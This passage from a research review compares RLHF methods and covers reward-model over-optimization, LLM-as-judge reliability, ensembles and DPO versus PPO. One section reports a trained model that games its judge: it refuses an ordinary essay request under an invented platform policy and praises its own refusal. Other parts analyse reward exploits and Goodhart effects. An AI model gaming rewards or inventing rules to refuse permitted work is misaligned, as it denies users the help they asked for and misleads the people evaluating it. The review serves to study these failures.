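Dubois and colleagues also trained the methods on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same answer to the same question. On individual comparisons, the best GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three people 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the whole pool. But training on GPT-4's labels put the methods in the wrong order, with best-of-1024 well ahead of PPO, which had won in the human experiment. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the methods pushed the proxy reward higher. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but with GPT-4's labels win rates kept rising.

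A synthetic annotator can match people better on average and still be far more consistent than they are. The team measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool, 26% for the pool without coin tosses and 10% for GPT-4.

The coin tosses pull every probability halfway towards 50%, so a pair that the pool would split 70 to 30 becomes 60 to 40. The same answer is still preferred, so a reward model with unlimited data would learn the same order of answers as it would from clean labels. With limited data, it needs about four times as many comparisons for the same precision, because the signal is half as strong. The 10,000 noisy labels were therefore about as informative as 2,500 clean ones, and the reward model made larger errors.

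Gao and colleagues' curves suggest why this changed the winner. Best-of-n leads while the gold score is still rising, but PPO reaches a higher peak. With clean labels, the experiment may end before the scores peak, while best-of-n is still ahead. Noisy labels take both methods past their peaks, which in AlpacaFarm came at about 16 samples for best-of-n and after 40 to 80 of 390 steps for PPO. PPO would still have won if best-of-n had been stopped at its peak, because best-of-16 had a human win rate of only 51%.

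Random errors alone would not produce the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly:

gain in true score = gain in proxy score × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of real improvement. Real quality declines only if the errors grow as answers become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. A reward model trained on fewer reliable comparisons is probably more prone to such mistakes.

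In further tests by Dubois and colleagues, randomly reversing labels contributed more to over-optimization than the variety of annotators did. Without reversals, best-of-n kept improving with more samples, whether the labels came from GPT-4 alone or from all 13 annotators. Adding reversals caused over-optimization in both cases, most strongly with all 13 annotators.

However, the team had to choose the amount of noise in the simulator. They tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused over-optimization, which they already knew happened with human labels. The order of PPO and best-of-1024 depends on over-optimization, so the simulator's success on that pair is partly due to the choice of rate. Its success in placing expert iteration and Binary FeedME below them depends less on that choice. A new group of annotators, or a larger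 set of comparisons, might need a different rate, and a researcher would need human data to find it.

### Preferences built on an assumption

A gold model chooses between two answers by comparing their scores, and a proxy reward model is fitted on the assumption that annotators choose the same way. The assumption is therefore correct in the experiment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied how this assumption affects reward learning, using simple navigation tasks instead of language.

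In such tasks, people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual learner assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the one with less regret, meaning that it falls less far short of the best available decisions:

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position)

Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car steering away from a wall with only a scrape. The first clip has a higher total reward because the car has lost nothing yet. The second clip is better when judged by regret, because its driver did the best thing possible and ended up safe.

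In simulation, each learner was trained on preferences generated by its own rule. Over 100 random delivery tasks, the regret-based learner reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the other learner at every dataset size, with and without noise. This shows how well each learner would work if people followed its rule exactly, but not how well either would work on preferences that follow the other rule, or which rule people follow. A simulator that used only one rule would probably have favoured the learner that assumed that rule, whether or not people follow it.

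Knox and colleagues then collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who had first learned to play one delivery task. The regret rule predicted these choices best, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The regret-based learner also reached near-optimal behaviour more often when it had fewer than about 90 choices to learn from. With 180 or more, both learners always reached it. The human test therefore confirmed the synthetic order, but the order mattered less in practice when there was more data.

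The two rules give the same result when both clips begin in the same position, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions, so this finding alone would not change the ranking of methods for single-turn chat. But synthetic judges could also differ from people in other ways. People may weigh the accuracy, tone and length of an answer in ways that no single score captures, while a gold model always gives each answer a single score. A method that drops the single-score assumption would therefore gain no advantage from doing so in a gold experiment.

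### Ensembles under gold scoring and on human data

Reward model ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer, offer a check on gold experiments because different teams have tried them with synthetic and with human labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The proxies differed only in the random seed for this training. The team compared three ways of combining their scores:

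mean = average of the five scores

worst case = lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted = average − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose the five proxies score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all of them score another answer 1.8. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.8, because of one high score. The second has the higher worst-case score, 1.8 to 1, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score, 1.8 to 0 with λ at 0.5.

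With up to 12,500 samples, best-of-n did not over-optimize the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scores, even when the team reversed a quarter of the labels. It did over-optimize the mean score when labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single proxies by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. PPO also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to avoid over-optimizing the two cautious scores. With a single proxy, it needed a weight of 0.2, which badly limited the improvement. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate over-optimization.

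*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found a similar benefit for PPO with a version that needs fewer computing resources because three scoring heads share one network. It also used a gold model as the truth.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human choices between summaries and between chat answers, and on human labels for whether a text supports a claim. They pretrained five versions of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members share pretraining, like those of Coste and colleagues. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on summaries and chat, when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top scores went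 to different answers more than half the time.

Ensembles again beat single reward models when a larger reward model judged best-of-n summaries against the SFT model's. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons, those chosen by an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble with separate pretraining won 90.0%.

Even the best ensembles failed to correct some errors. After reinforcement learning on the chat data, about half the answers contained lists. Only 8% did in the training data, where lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Models trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote short ones that left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so neither their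 average score nor their disagreement revealed the problem.

The main comparison in the gold experiments held on human data, where an ensemble also beat a single reward model. But the experiments understated how much of the problem remained, because they treated the gold model's scores as correct. An ensemble can correct the accidental errors that individual proxies make in imitating the gold model, but not the gold model's own errors in predicting human preferences.

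The best way to combine the scores also changed. Coste and colleagues got their best results with cautious scores, and the mean failed under noise. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the worst-case score was generally inferior to the alternatives and that the mean was usually the best or close to it. The change in labels may not fully explain the difference, because Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64 samples for best-of-n, and a cautious score matters most under heavy optimization. Still, a developer who chose the worst-case score based on the gold results could have done better with the mean.

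Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the judge's training affected how much over-optimization they could detect. Their main judge was trained on the same human choices as the reward models used in training. When they used a second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on those choices, they found more cases in which win rates fell as reinforcement learning moved the model further from its starting point. A judge that shares training data with the reward model tends to share its mistakes. Both judges were models, so this is indirect evidence about people.

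### Strong language models as gold judges

By 2026 researchers were using large language models as gold judges, often models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These judges are much better than those of 2023. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that strong judges can agree with people about as much as people agree with each other, but even the best differ from people in systematic ways. A training method that searches for high scores can find these differences.

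In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to do this by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then used each small judge to supply the reward for GRPO and had the gold judge score the resulting models.

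The table gives each small judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and what happened when it supplied the reward:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold judge | Result under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Over-optimization |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria | 89.7 | Over-optimization |
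| 8B, reasoning, not imitating the gold judge's | 86.0 | Over-optimization |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

A judge's agreement on fixed answers did not predict whether training with it led to high gold scores. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table and still led to high gold scores, while the 14B judge with marking criteria had the highest agreement but did not. This matches the AlpacaFarm result, in which the annotator that agreed best with people gave the wrong order. In both cases, the result depended on how the judge responded to answers that training had pushed towards high scores, which a test on ordinary answers does not measure.

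Reasoning judges were clearly the better source of reward by the gold judge's scores, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B judge had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay on the habits that lead to success, the model replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The model used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs the team inspected.

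No human raters scored these outputs, but a user who wanted the essay would not have got it. The policy had learned to write what the judge scored highly instead of what people would find helpful. The gold ranking was in this case no guide to which kind of judge trains a more helpful assistant. People might well have reversed it by preferring an early version of a model trained with a judge that does not reason.

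The strategy emerged late. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter experiment might have missed it. The team had already written rules against such tricks into the judge's prompt, and further changes to it did not help. Gao and colleagues had expected their curves to break down once models could actively manipulate a reward model, but thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do so. Here the gold score kept rising under heavy optimization while the answers became useless, which makes the failure harder to notice than ordinary over-optimization, where the gold score falls.

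Changing the judge did not prevent this either. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A Llama model trained with a judge that compares pairs learned similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements that the model had made up as the user's own. Qwen models trained with the single-answer judges scored lower on the benchmark, so the strategy does not always transfer to a new judge.

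Many papers check their results by using another language model as a judge. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), which introduces a method for adapting training prompts to the model's current ability, replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the final judge. Its method had the highest average with both judges, scoring 55.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro against 54.2 for the nearest rival. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of GPT-5-mini, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that both judges share. Liu and colleagues' results show that judges from different model generations can share a large weakness.

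Human raters can rule out the possibility that training only taught a model to please LLM judges, and a small sample may be enough to catch a gross failure. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-experts compared a model trained by reinforcement learning with its starting point, without knowing which was which. Four LLM judges preferred the trained model in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. By majority vote, people preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. If training had only taught the model to please judges, people should have preferred the starting model or seen no difference. But comparing a trained model with its starting point is much easier than deciding which of two good methods is better. With about 40% of human verdicts tied, detecting a gap of a few points between two methods would take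 far more comparisons.

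## DPO against PPO, from film-review sentiment to chat

DPO and PPO are the best-documented pair of methods. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, first tested it on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a task with an exact objective, and it beat PPO. PPO mostly came out ahead in studies from 2024 and 2025 that trained chat models with both methods. This reversal may not be a failure of transfer, because the later studies also differed in where the training pairs came from, how well PPO was working, and what procedure they called DPO.

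### The sentiment test

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb film reviews, then used it to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings of two to eight tokens. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and each of the six possible pairs per opening became a training comparison, with the more positive text marked as preferred. DPO trained on these 150,000 pairs. PPO trained against a reward model fitted to the same pairs and, in separate runs, against the classifier's score itself. The classifier also scored the trained models' outputs, so the objective was measured exactly.

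The team judged each method by its average reward and the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model, because a method can often gain reward just by moving the model further. They made 22 training runs across all the methods, with different limits on that movement, and plotted reward against KL divergence, measuring both every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, ahead even of PPO trained on the true reward.

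That last result, in which DPO did better, implies that PPO stopped short of its own optimum. For any KL divergence there is a highest attainable reward. If PPO had optimized the true reward perfectly, it would have reached that limit, and DPO could have matched it but not beaten it.

This happened even though Rafailov and colleagues had worked to improve PPO. They ran two versions with the true reward: an off-the-shelf implementation and their own, which had normalized rewards, 1,024 samples per step and further tuning. They suggest that PPO's updates are noisy unless it has a good estimate of the reward to expect on each prompt, which is hard to learn. DPO doesn't need this estimate because the quantity cancels out.

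A method that leads on this plot also may not lead in human comparisons, because readers see a model's answers but not how far the model has moved from the reference model. A method that needs twice the KL divergence to reach the same reward does worse on the plot, but might tie when people compare the answers.

### Summaries and dialogue in the same paper

The next task was to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons from an earlier project. DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. At a sampling temperature of 0, PPO's best setting, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO deteriorated much more than DPO. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

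Rafailov and colleagues then asked people to compare summaries with those PPO produced at temperature 0, and checked GPT-4's judgments against the human ones. They used two prompts for GPT-4, one asking only which summary covered the important points better and the other also asking for concision.

| Judge | DPO preferred to PPO | SFT model preferred to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% |
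| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% |
| People | 58% | 43% |

People preferred DPO by nearly three standard errors if the 272 human responses are treated as independent, but some responses concerned the same pair of summaries, so the real uncertainty is larger. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 picked PPO slightly more often, because it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Yet its agreement with individual people was higher with this prompt than with the concise one (70% against 67%). A team that chose its judge by agreement rate and skipped the human study could therefore have concluded, contrary to the human judgments, that DPO's win on sentiment did not carry over to summaries.

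The chat test was much weaker. It used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers from a large, unidentified language model. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO but used a PPO model that somebody else had trained. They found no prompt or temperature at which the PPO model beat the untuned Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better. The paper therefore includes a human comparison of DPO and PPO on summaries but no fair comparison on chat.

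### PPO moves ahead

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (April 2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues made the missing comparison. (They are a different team from the one behind Pairwise Cringe.) They trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogues and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.611. An iterative version of DPO, trained on the model's own answers as labelled by a reward model, scored 0.678. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

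The same team compared the methods on programming problems, where test cases determine whether a program works. This objective is as exact as film-review sentiment, but the methods ranked in the opposite order. The table gives the percentage of problems that Code Llama 34B solved with at least one of five programs.

| Method | Introductory | Interview level | Competition level |
|---|---|---|---|
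| SFT model | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO, improved version | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

The improved version of PPO normalized the advantages, used much larger batches, and slowly updated the KL penalty's reference model toward the model being trained. Without these changes, PPO would have finished last. On a harder set of problems, offline DPO solved none, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO solved 22.4%.

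Two months later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, reported a much smaller gap. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on each of five preference datasets, and evaluated it on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Both methods used the same comparisons, DPO directly and PPO through a reward model trained on them. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

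| Dataset | DPO, overall | PPO, overall | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.6 |

PPO led overall on all five datasets, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the methods were equal. Its average lead was only 0.7 points, whereas switching from the Anthropic dialogues to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 3.2 points. PPO's average safety gain of 2.3 points came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the score rose from 67.3 with DPO to 79.4 with PPO.

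On instruction-following, the category closest to general chat, DPO and PPO had almost the same average score. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. It must therefore have scored below DPO elsewhere in the category, most likely on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as "do not use commas".

In *RLHF roundup*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert, a co-author, describes the PPO models as very wordy and warns against trusting AlpacaEval blindly. He also mentions private conversations in which people in industry put PPO's advantage at "well more than 5% on average". His team did not find a gap of that size, and neither a larger reward model nor extra reasoning prompts reliably produced one.

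Bhaskar, Ye and Chen found a wider gap on chat in a controlled comparison, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (September 2025). They used the same reward model and about 7,500 real user prompts for every method, and sampled the DPO pairs from each model's own answers before training began. They trained every model twice, once to answer immediately and once to reason first. The table shows average scores on three chat benchmarks, all judged by language models.

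| Starting model (after SFT) | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning first | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 |

PPO beat DPO in every row, by 3.5 to 7.5 points, and GRPO beat both. The IFEval results again differed. On the four Llama models, including two that started from the Instruct version, DPO scored 1.7 to 14.4 points higher than PPO. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the poor IFEval scores of all their models to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether an answer follows such precise instructions. PPO probably lost more because it optimized that reward harder. Their human evaluation compared only GRPO models with each other and with a larger Llama, so people did not judge PPO against DPO. They did not do so in the 2024 comparisons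 described above either.

Results from 2026 depend on the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training directly on a reward, using the Anthropic dialogues. After SFT, DPO's win rate was higher on a Qwen model (82.0% against 73.8%) and lower on a Gemma model (54.2% against 75.9%). These rates are measured against each family's original model, and the paper cautions that they do not rank the methods head to head. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a carefully tuned PPO can equal or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

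### Answers nobody compared

In the sentiment test, the model being trained had written both texts in every pair, but chat datasets often contain answers from other models. Lanchantin and colleagues say DPO has the advantage that its loss works whoever wrote the answers, so developers can reuse existing data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, however, that the original account of DPO leaves out how the answers were generated, and that a fixed dataset seldom covers enough of what a strong model might say.

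A case with three possible answers shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the data contain a single comparison, in which A beat B, and that C never appears. Here are two models that training could produce:

| | Starting model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (preferred) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Probability of B (rejected) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C (never compared) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
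| DPO loss, with β at 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.31 | 1.83 |

The DPO loss depends only on how much A has gained relative to B. Both models make A eight times as likely as B, so their loss is the same, even though Model Y nearly always answers C, which nobody has evaluated and which could be excellent or gibberish.

PPO would treat the two models very differently, because it would sample C from Model Y nine times out of ten, score it, and subtract a penalty for the larger KL divergence. If the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, PPO's objective with the same β is higher for Model Y only if C scores above about 1.08, which is more than A. PPO therefore makes Model Y less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the reward model wasn't trained on C either and could score it that high by mistake.

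Xu, Fu and colleagues use a similar example in which the starting model never produces C. DPO can still minimize its loss while giving C a probability of 90%, but PPO cannot reach that solution because the KL penalty would be infinite. They prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but not the other way round. When they trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

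Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a general condition. Their bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best one has the form

shortfall ≤ constant × C × √(error of the learned reward on the starting model's answers)

where C is the largest factor by which a model could raise the probability of any answer. For DPO, C has to allow for every possible model. For PPO, it only has to allow for models near the starting point, because a reward that stays between −R and R keeps the KL divergence below 2R/β. With R at 1 and β at 0.1 the limit is 20, which is loose but finite. DPO has no such limit, and Song and colleagues prove that it can fail completely even when its implied reward is accurate on the answers the starting model gives.

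They also tested the explanation with HyPO, a method that keeps DPO's loss and pairs but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabeled answers from the model in training. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49, averaged over three runs. On chat with Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected win rate rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. Both methods used the same comparisons, so the gain must have come from controlling the model's behavior on answers outside them.

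A safety experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues shows how much of DPO's deficit this might explain. They started with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions and trained it on pairs labelled for both safety and helpfulness.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO on the model's own answers, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
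| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Bringing the model closer to the data helped, and labelling the model's own answers brought DPO level with PPO on safety. A gap in helpfulness remained, so coverage explains only part of the difference between the two methods in this case.

The effect can appear on exact objectives too. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) measures whether outputs keep a required format. GRPO kept it every time, even without a KL penalty, because any badly formatted answer it sampled immediately received a reward of −1. DPO failed when the KL penalty was weak, because its training pairs did not discourage formats that were absent from them.

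Answers from other models can cause a further problem. Suppose the starting model is 40 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one. If training improves those odds tenfold, the DPO loss falls, but the model is still four times as likely to give the rejected answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, 2026) prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the ideal model under the KL penalty prefers the answers people preferred, and they report that real training often violates this condition.

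Moving probability to unseen answers can sometimes help. Song and colleagues show that when the data lack the best answer, DPO can improve a model while making both answers in a pair less likely, provided that the model generalizes in the right direction. For example, if people always preferred the shorter of two long answers, a model could learn to write answers shorter than any in the data.

### Why the winner changed

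The evidence is poor for the simplest explanation, that an exact test misled researchers about human preferences. If exactness were the cause, DPO should win when a program scores the outputs, and PPO should win when people do. Instead, PPO won on programming problems scored with test cases, and people preferred DPO's summaries. In the original paper, the sentiment test also correctly predicted the human result.

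Another possibility is that PPO was under-tuned in the first comparison. In the sentiment test, PPO almost certainly fell short of its optimum, because DPO could not otherwise have beaten it on the true reward at the same KL divergence. Results on Reddit summaries also suggest under-tuning. Song and colleagues note that another team's PPO results on this task were better than HyPO's, which were better than DPO's. The 2023 comparison had ranked DPO above PPO on the same task, although the base models differed.

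Tuning explains less of the difference between PPO and DPO on chat. In the experiments of Xu, Fu and colleagues, the changes that fixed PPO's poor results on programming raised its score on the Anthropic dialogues only from 0.706 to 0.718, and basic PPO already scored well above DPO. Poor tuning can also put DPO at a disadvantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best β for chat was far below its usual value, so a study that tunes PPO carefully but leaves β at that value may be comparing PPO with a weak DPO.

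The third explanation is that studies have used the name "DPO" for different procedures. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) repeats the observation that an offline algorithm is in effect online if its data are continually refreshed. On the Anthropic dialogues, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. In the study by Lanchantin and colleagues, fully online DPO matched GRPO on maths and mostly beat it on chat. Fully online DPO also beat PPO in a benchmark by researchers at Google. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) improves offline DPO by fitting a separate preference model, but notes that iterative training may still do better on some tasks.

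This is the best explanation of DPO's later losses, but it doesn't explain its first win. DPO was also offline in the sentiment test, with pairs sampled once from the starting model. Bhaskar and colleagues used the same kind of pairs and found PPO clearly ahead on chat. Such pairs are therefore not enough to make offline DPO competitive on chat, though they may have been enough for film reviews, where the starting model already writes plenty of positive continuations and needs little change.

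The most likely explanation is that DPO won on sentiment because PPO was optimizing badly, and lost on chat mainly because DPO was run offline. Someone who chose DPO for chat in 2023 based on the sentiment test would have chosen poorly if they ran it offline and could have run PPO well instead, but reasonably if they went on to run DPO online.

None of these studies repeated the sentiment test with a better PPO or with pairs written by another model, which would separate the causes directly. Because the reward is exact, a researcher could also check with less compute by sampling many continuations from the starting model, weighting each by exp(r/β), as the formula for the ideal model requires, and estimating the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. Plotting that curve beside the others would show how far each method was from the optimum, and so how much of DPO's lead came from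 PPO falling short of it.

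## Which features of an objective change the winner

Online training beat offline training on both maths and chat, but DPO and PPO swapped ranks between film reviews and chat. Since only some rankings carry over, objectives must differ in ways that favour particular methods. Researchers have proposed three such differences: the errors in the reward, how much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one, and how well the models can represent the reward and the behaviour it calls for. These differences are distinct from exactness, so the best method can still differ between two objectives that a program scores.

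### Errors in the reward

Best-of-n is the simplest case because only the amount of search varies. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed. If the score measures quality exactly, the best of 4 answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 is 2.83 above it.

Now let 1% of answers be exploits, which the reward model ranks above all others although their true value is −1. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the sample contains one, so

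chance of an exploit = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

average true value = 0.99ⁿ × (gain without exploits) − (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, exact score | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.83 |
| True value, normally distributed errors | 0.73 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Chance of returning an exploit | 3.9% | 14.9% | 92.4% |
| True value, 1% exploits | 0.95 | 1.36 | −0.71 |

Adding exploits reverses the order of best-of-4 and best-of-256. Performance peaks at about 16 samples, and by about 128 the selected answer is no better than a random one. Yet the reward model puts more than 98% of random pairs in the right order, so it would score very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

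In the second row, the errors are independent of quality and vary as much as quality does. They shrink the gap between 4 and 256 samples from 1.80 to 1.27 but do not reverse it. The ranking therefore depends more on the kind of error found at the highest scores than on the average size of the errors. The same reasoning applies to any two methods that differ in how strongly they optimize the reward, such as PPO with a weak and a strong KL penalty.

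Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify which errors do this kind of damage. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and classify errors by the tails of their distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as the normal distribution is.

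If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then provably some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. For example, suppose the chance that the reward exceeds an answer's true value by more than t is 1/t². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 2,000. A model that gives such answers one time in a thousand gains about two points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million, it can gain the same two points by doing so one time in a million, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00001. In both cases the model otherwise behaves as before, so its true value hardly changes. The KL penalty cannot rule out such models, although training may not find them.

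If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty instead raises true value, and does so without limit if true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues find much the same contrast, under slightly stronger conditions, when they select answers whose reward exceeds a rising threshold, which resembles best-of-n. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to where it started if errors are heavy-tailed but keeps growing if they are light-tailed.

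The good result requires errors to be independent of true value. In one counterexample, true value has a standard deviation of 1. Middling answers, with true values between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The reward is right on average at every level of quality. But an extremely high score almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error, because excellent answers are rarer than errors of that size. As selection favors ever higher scores, the average true value therefore approaches 0.

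Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. On text written by a Llama chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Outputting the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These models therefore looked light-tailed, which by itself would predict no over-optimization. But Gao and colleagues had measured over-optimization, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that real errors depend on the quality of the answer.

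Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe both problems with a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at position u in the reward model's ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. Then

value of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

As the number of samples n grows, the weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ moves towards the top of the ranking. With 64 samples, about half of the weight lies in the top 1%. More samples can therefore do harm only if Q decreases somewhere, and with many samples only the top of the ranking matters. In the exploit example, Q rises up to the 99th percentile and then drops to −1.

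A fault confined to the top share δ of answers changes the result with n samples by at most n × δ times the range of true values. If exploits make up one answer in 10,000, an experiment with 16 samples will almost never include one. A test at low n can therefore rank two settings correctly without revealing that their order reverses at high n.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues argued in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If so, a developer could raise n until true reward stops improving and be sure they had found the best value. Gui and colleagues prove only that true reward changes direction no more often than Q does, so this stopping rule is safe if Q has a single peak, but not for every reward model.

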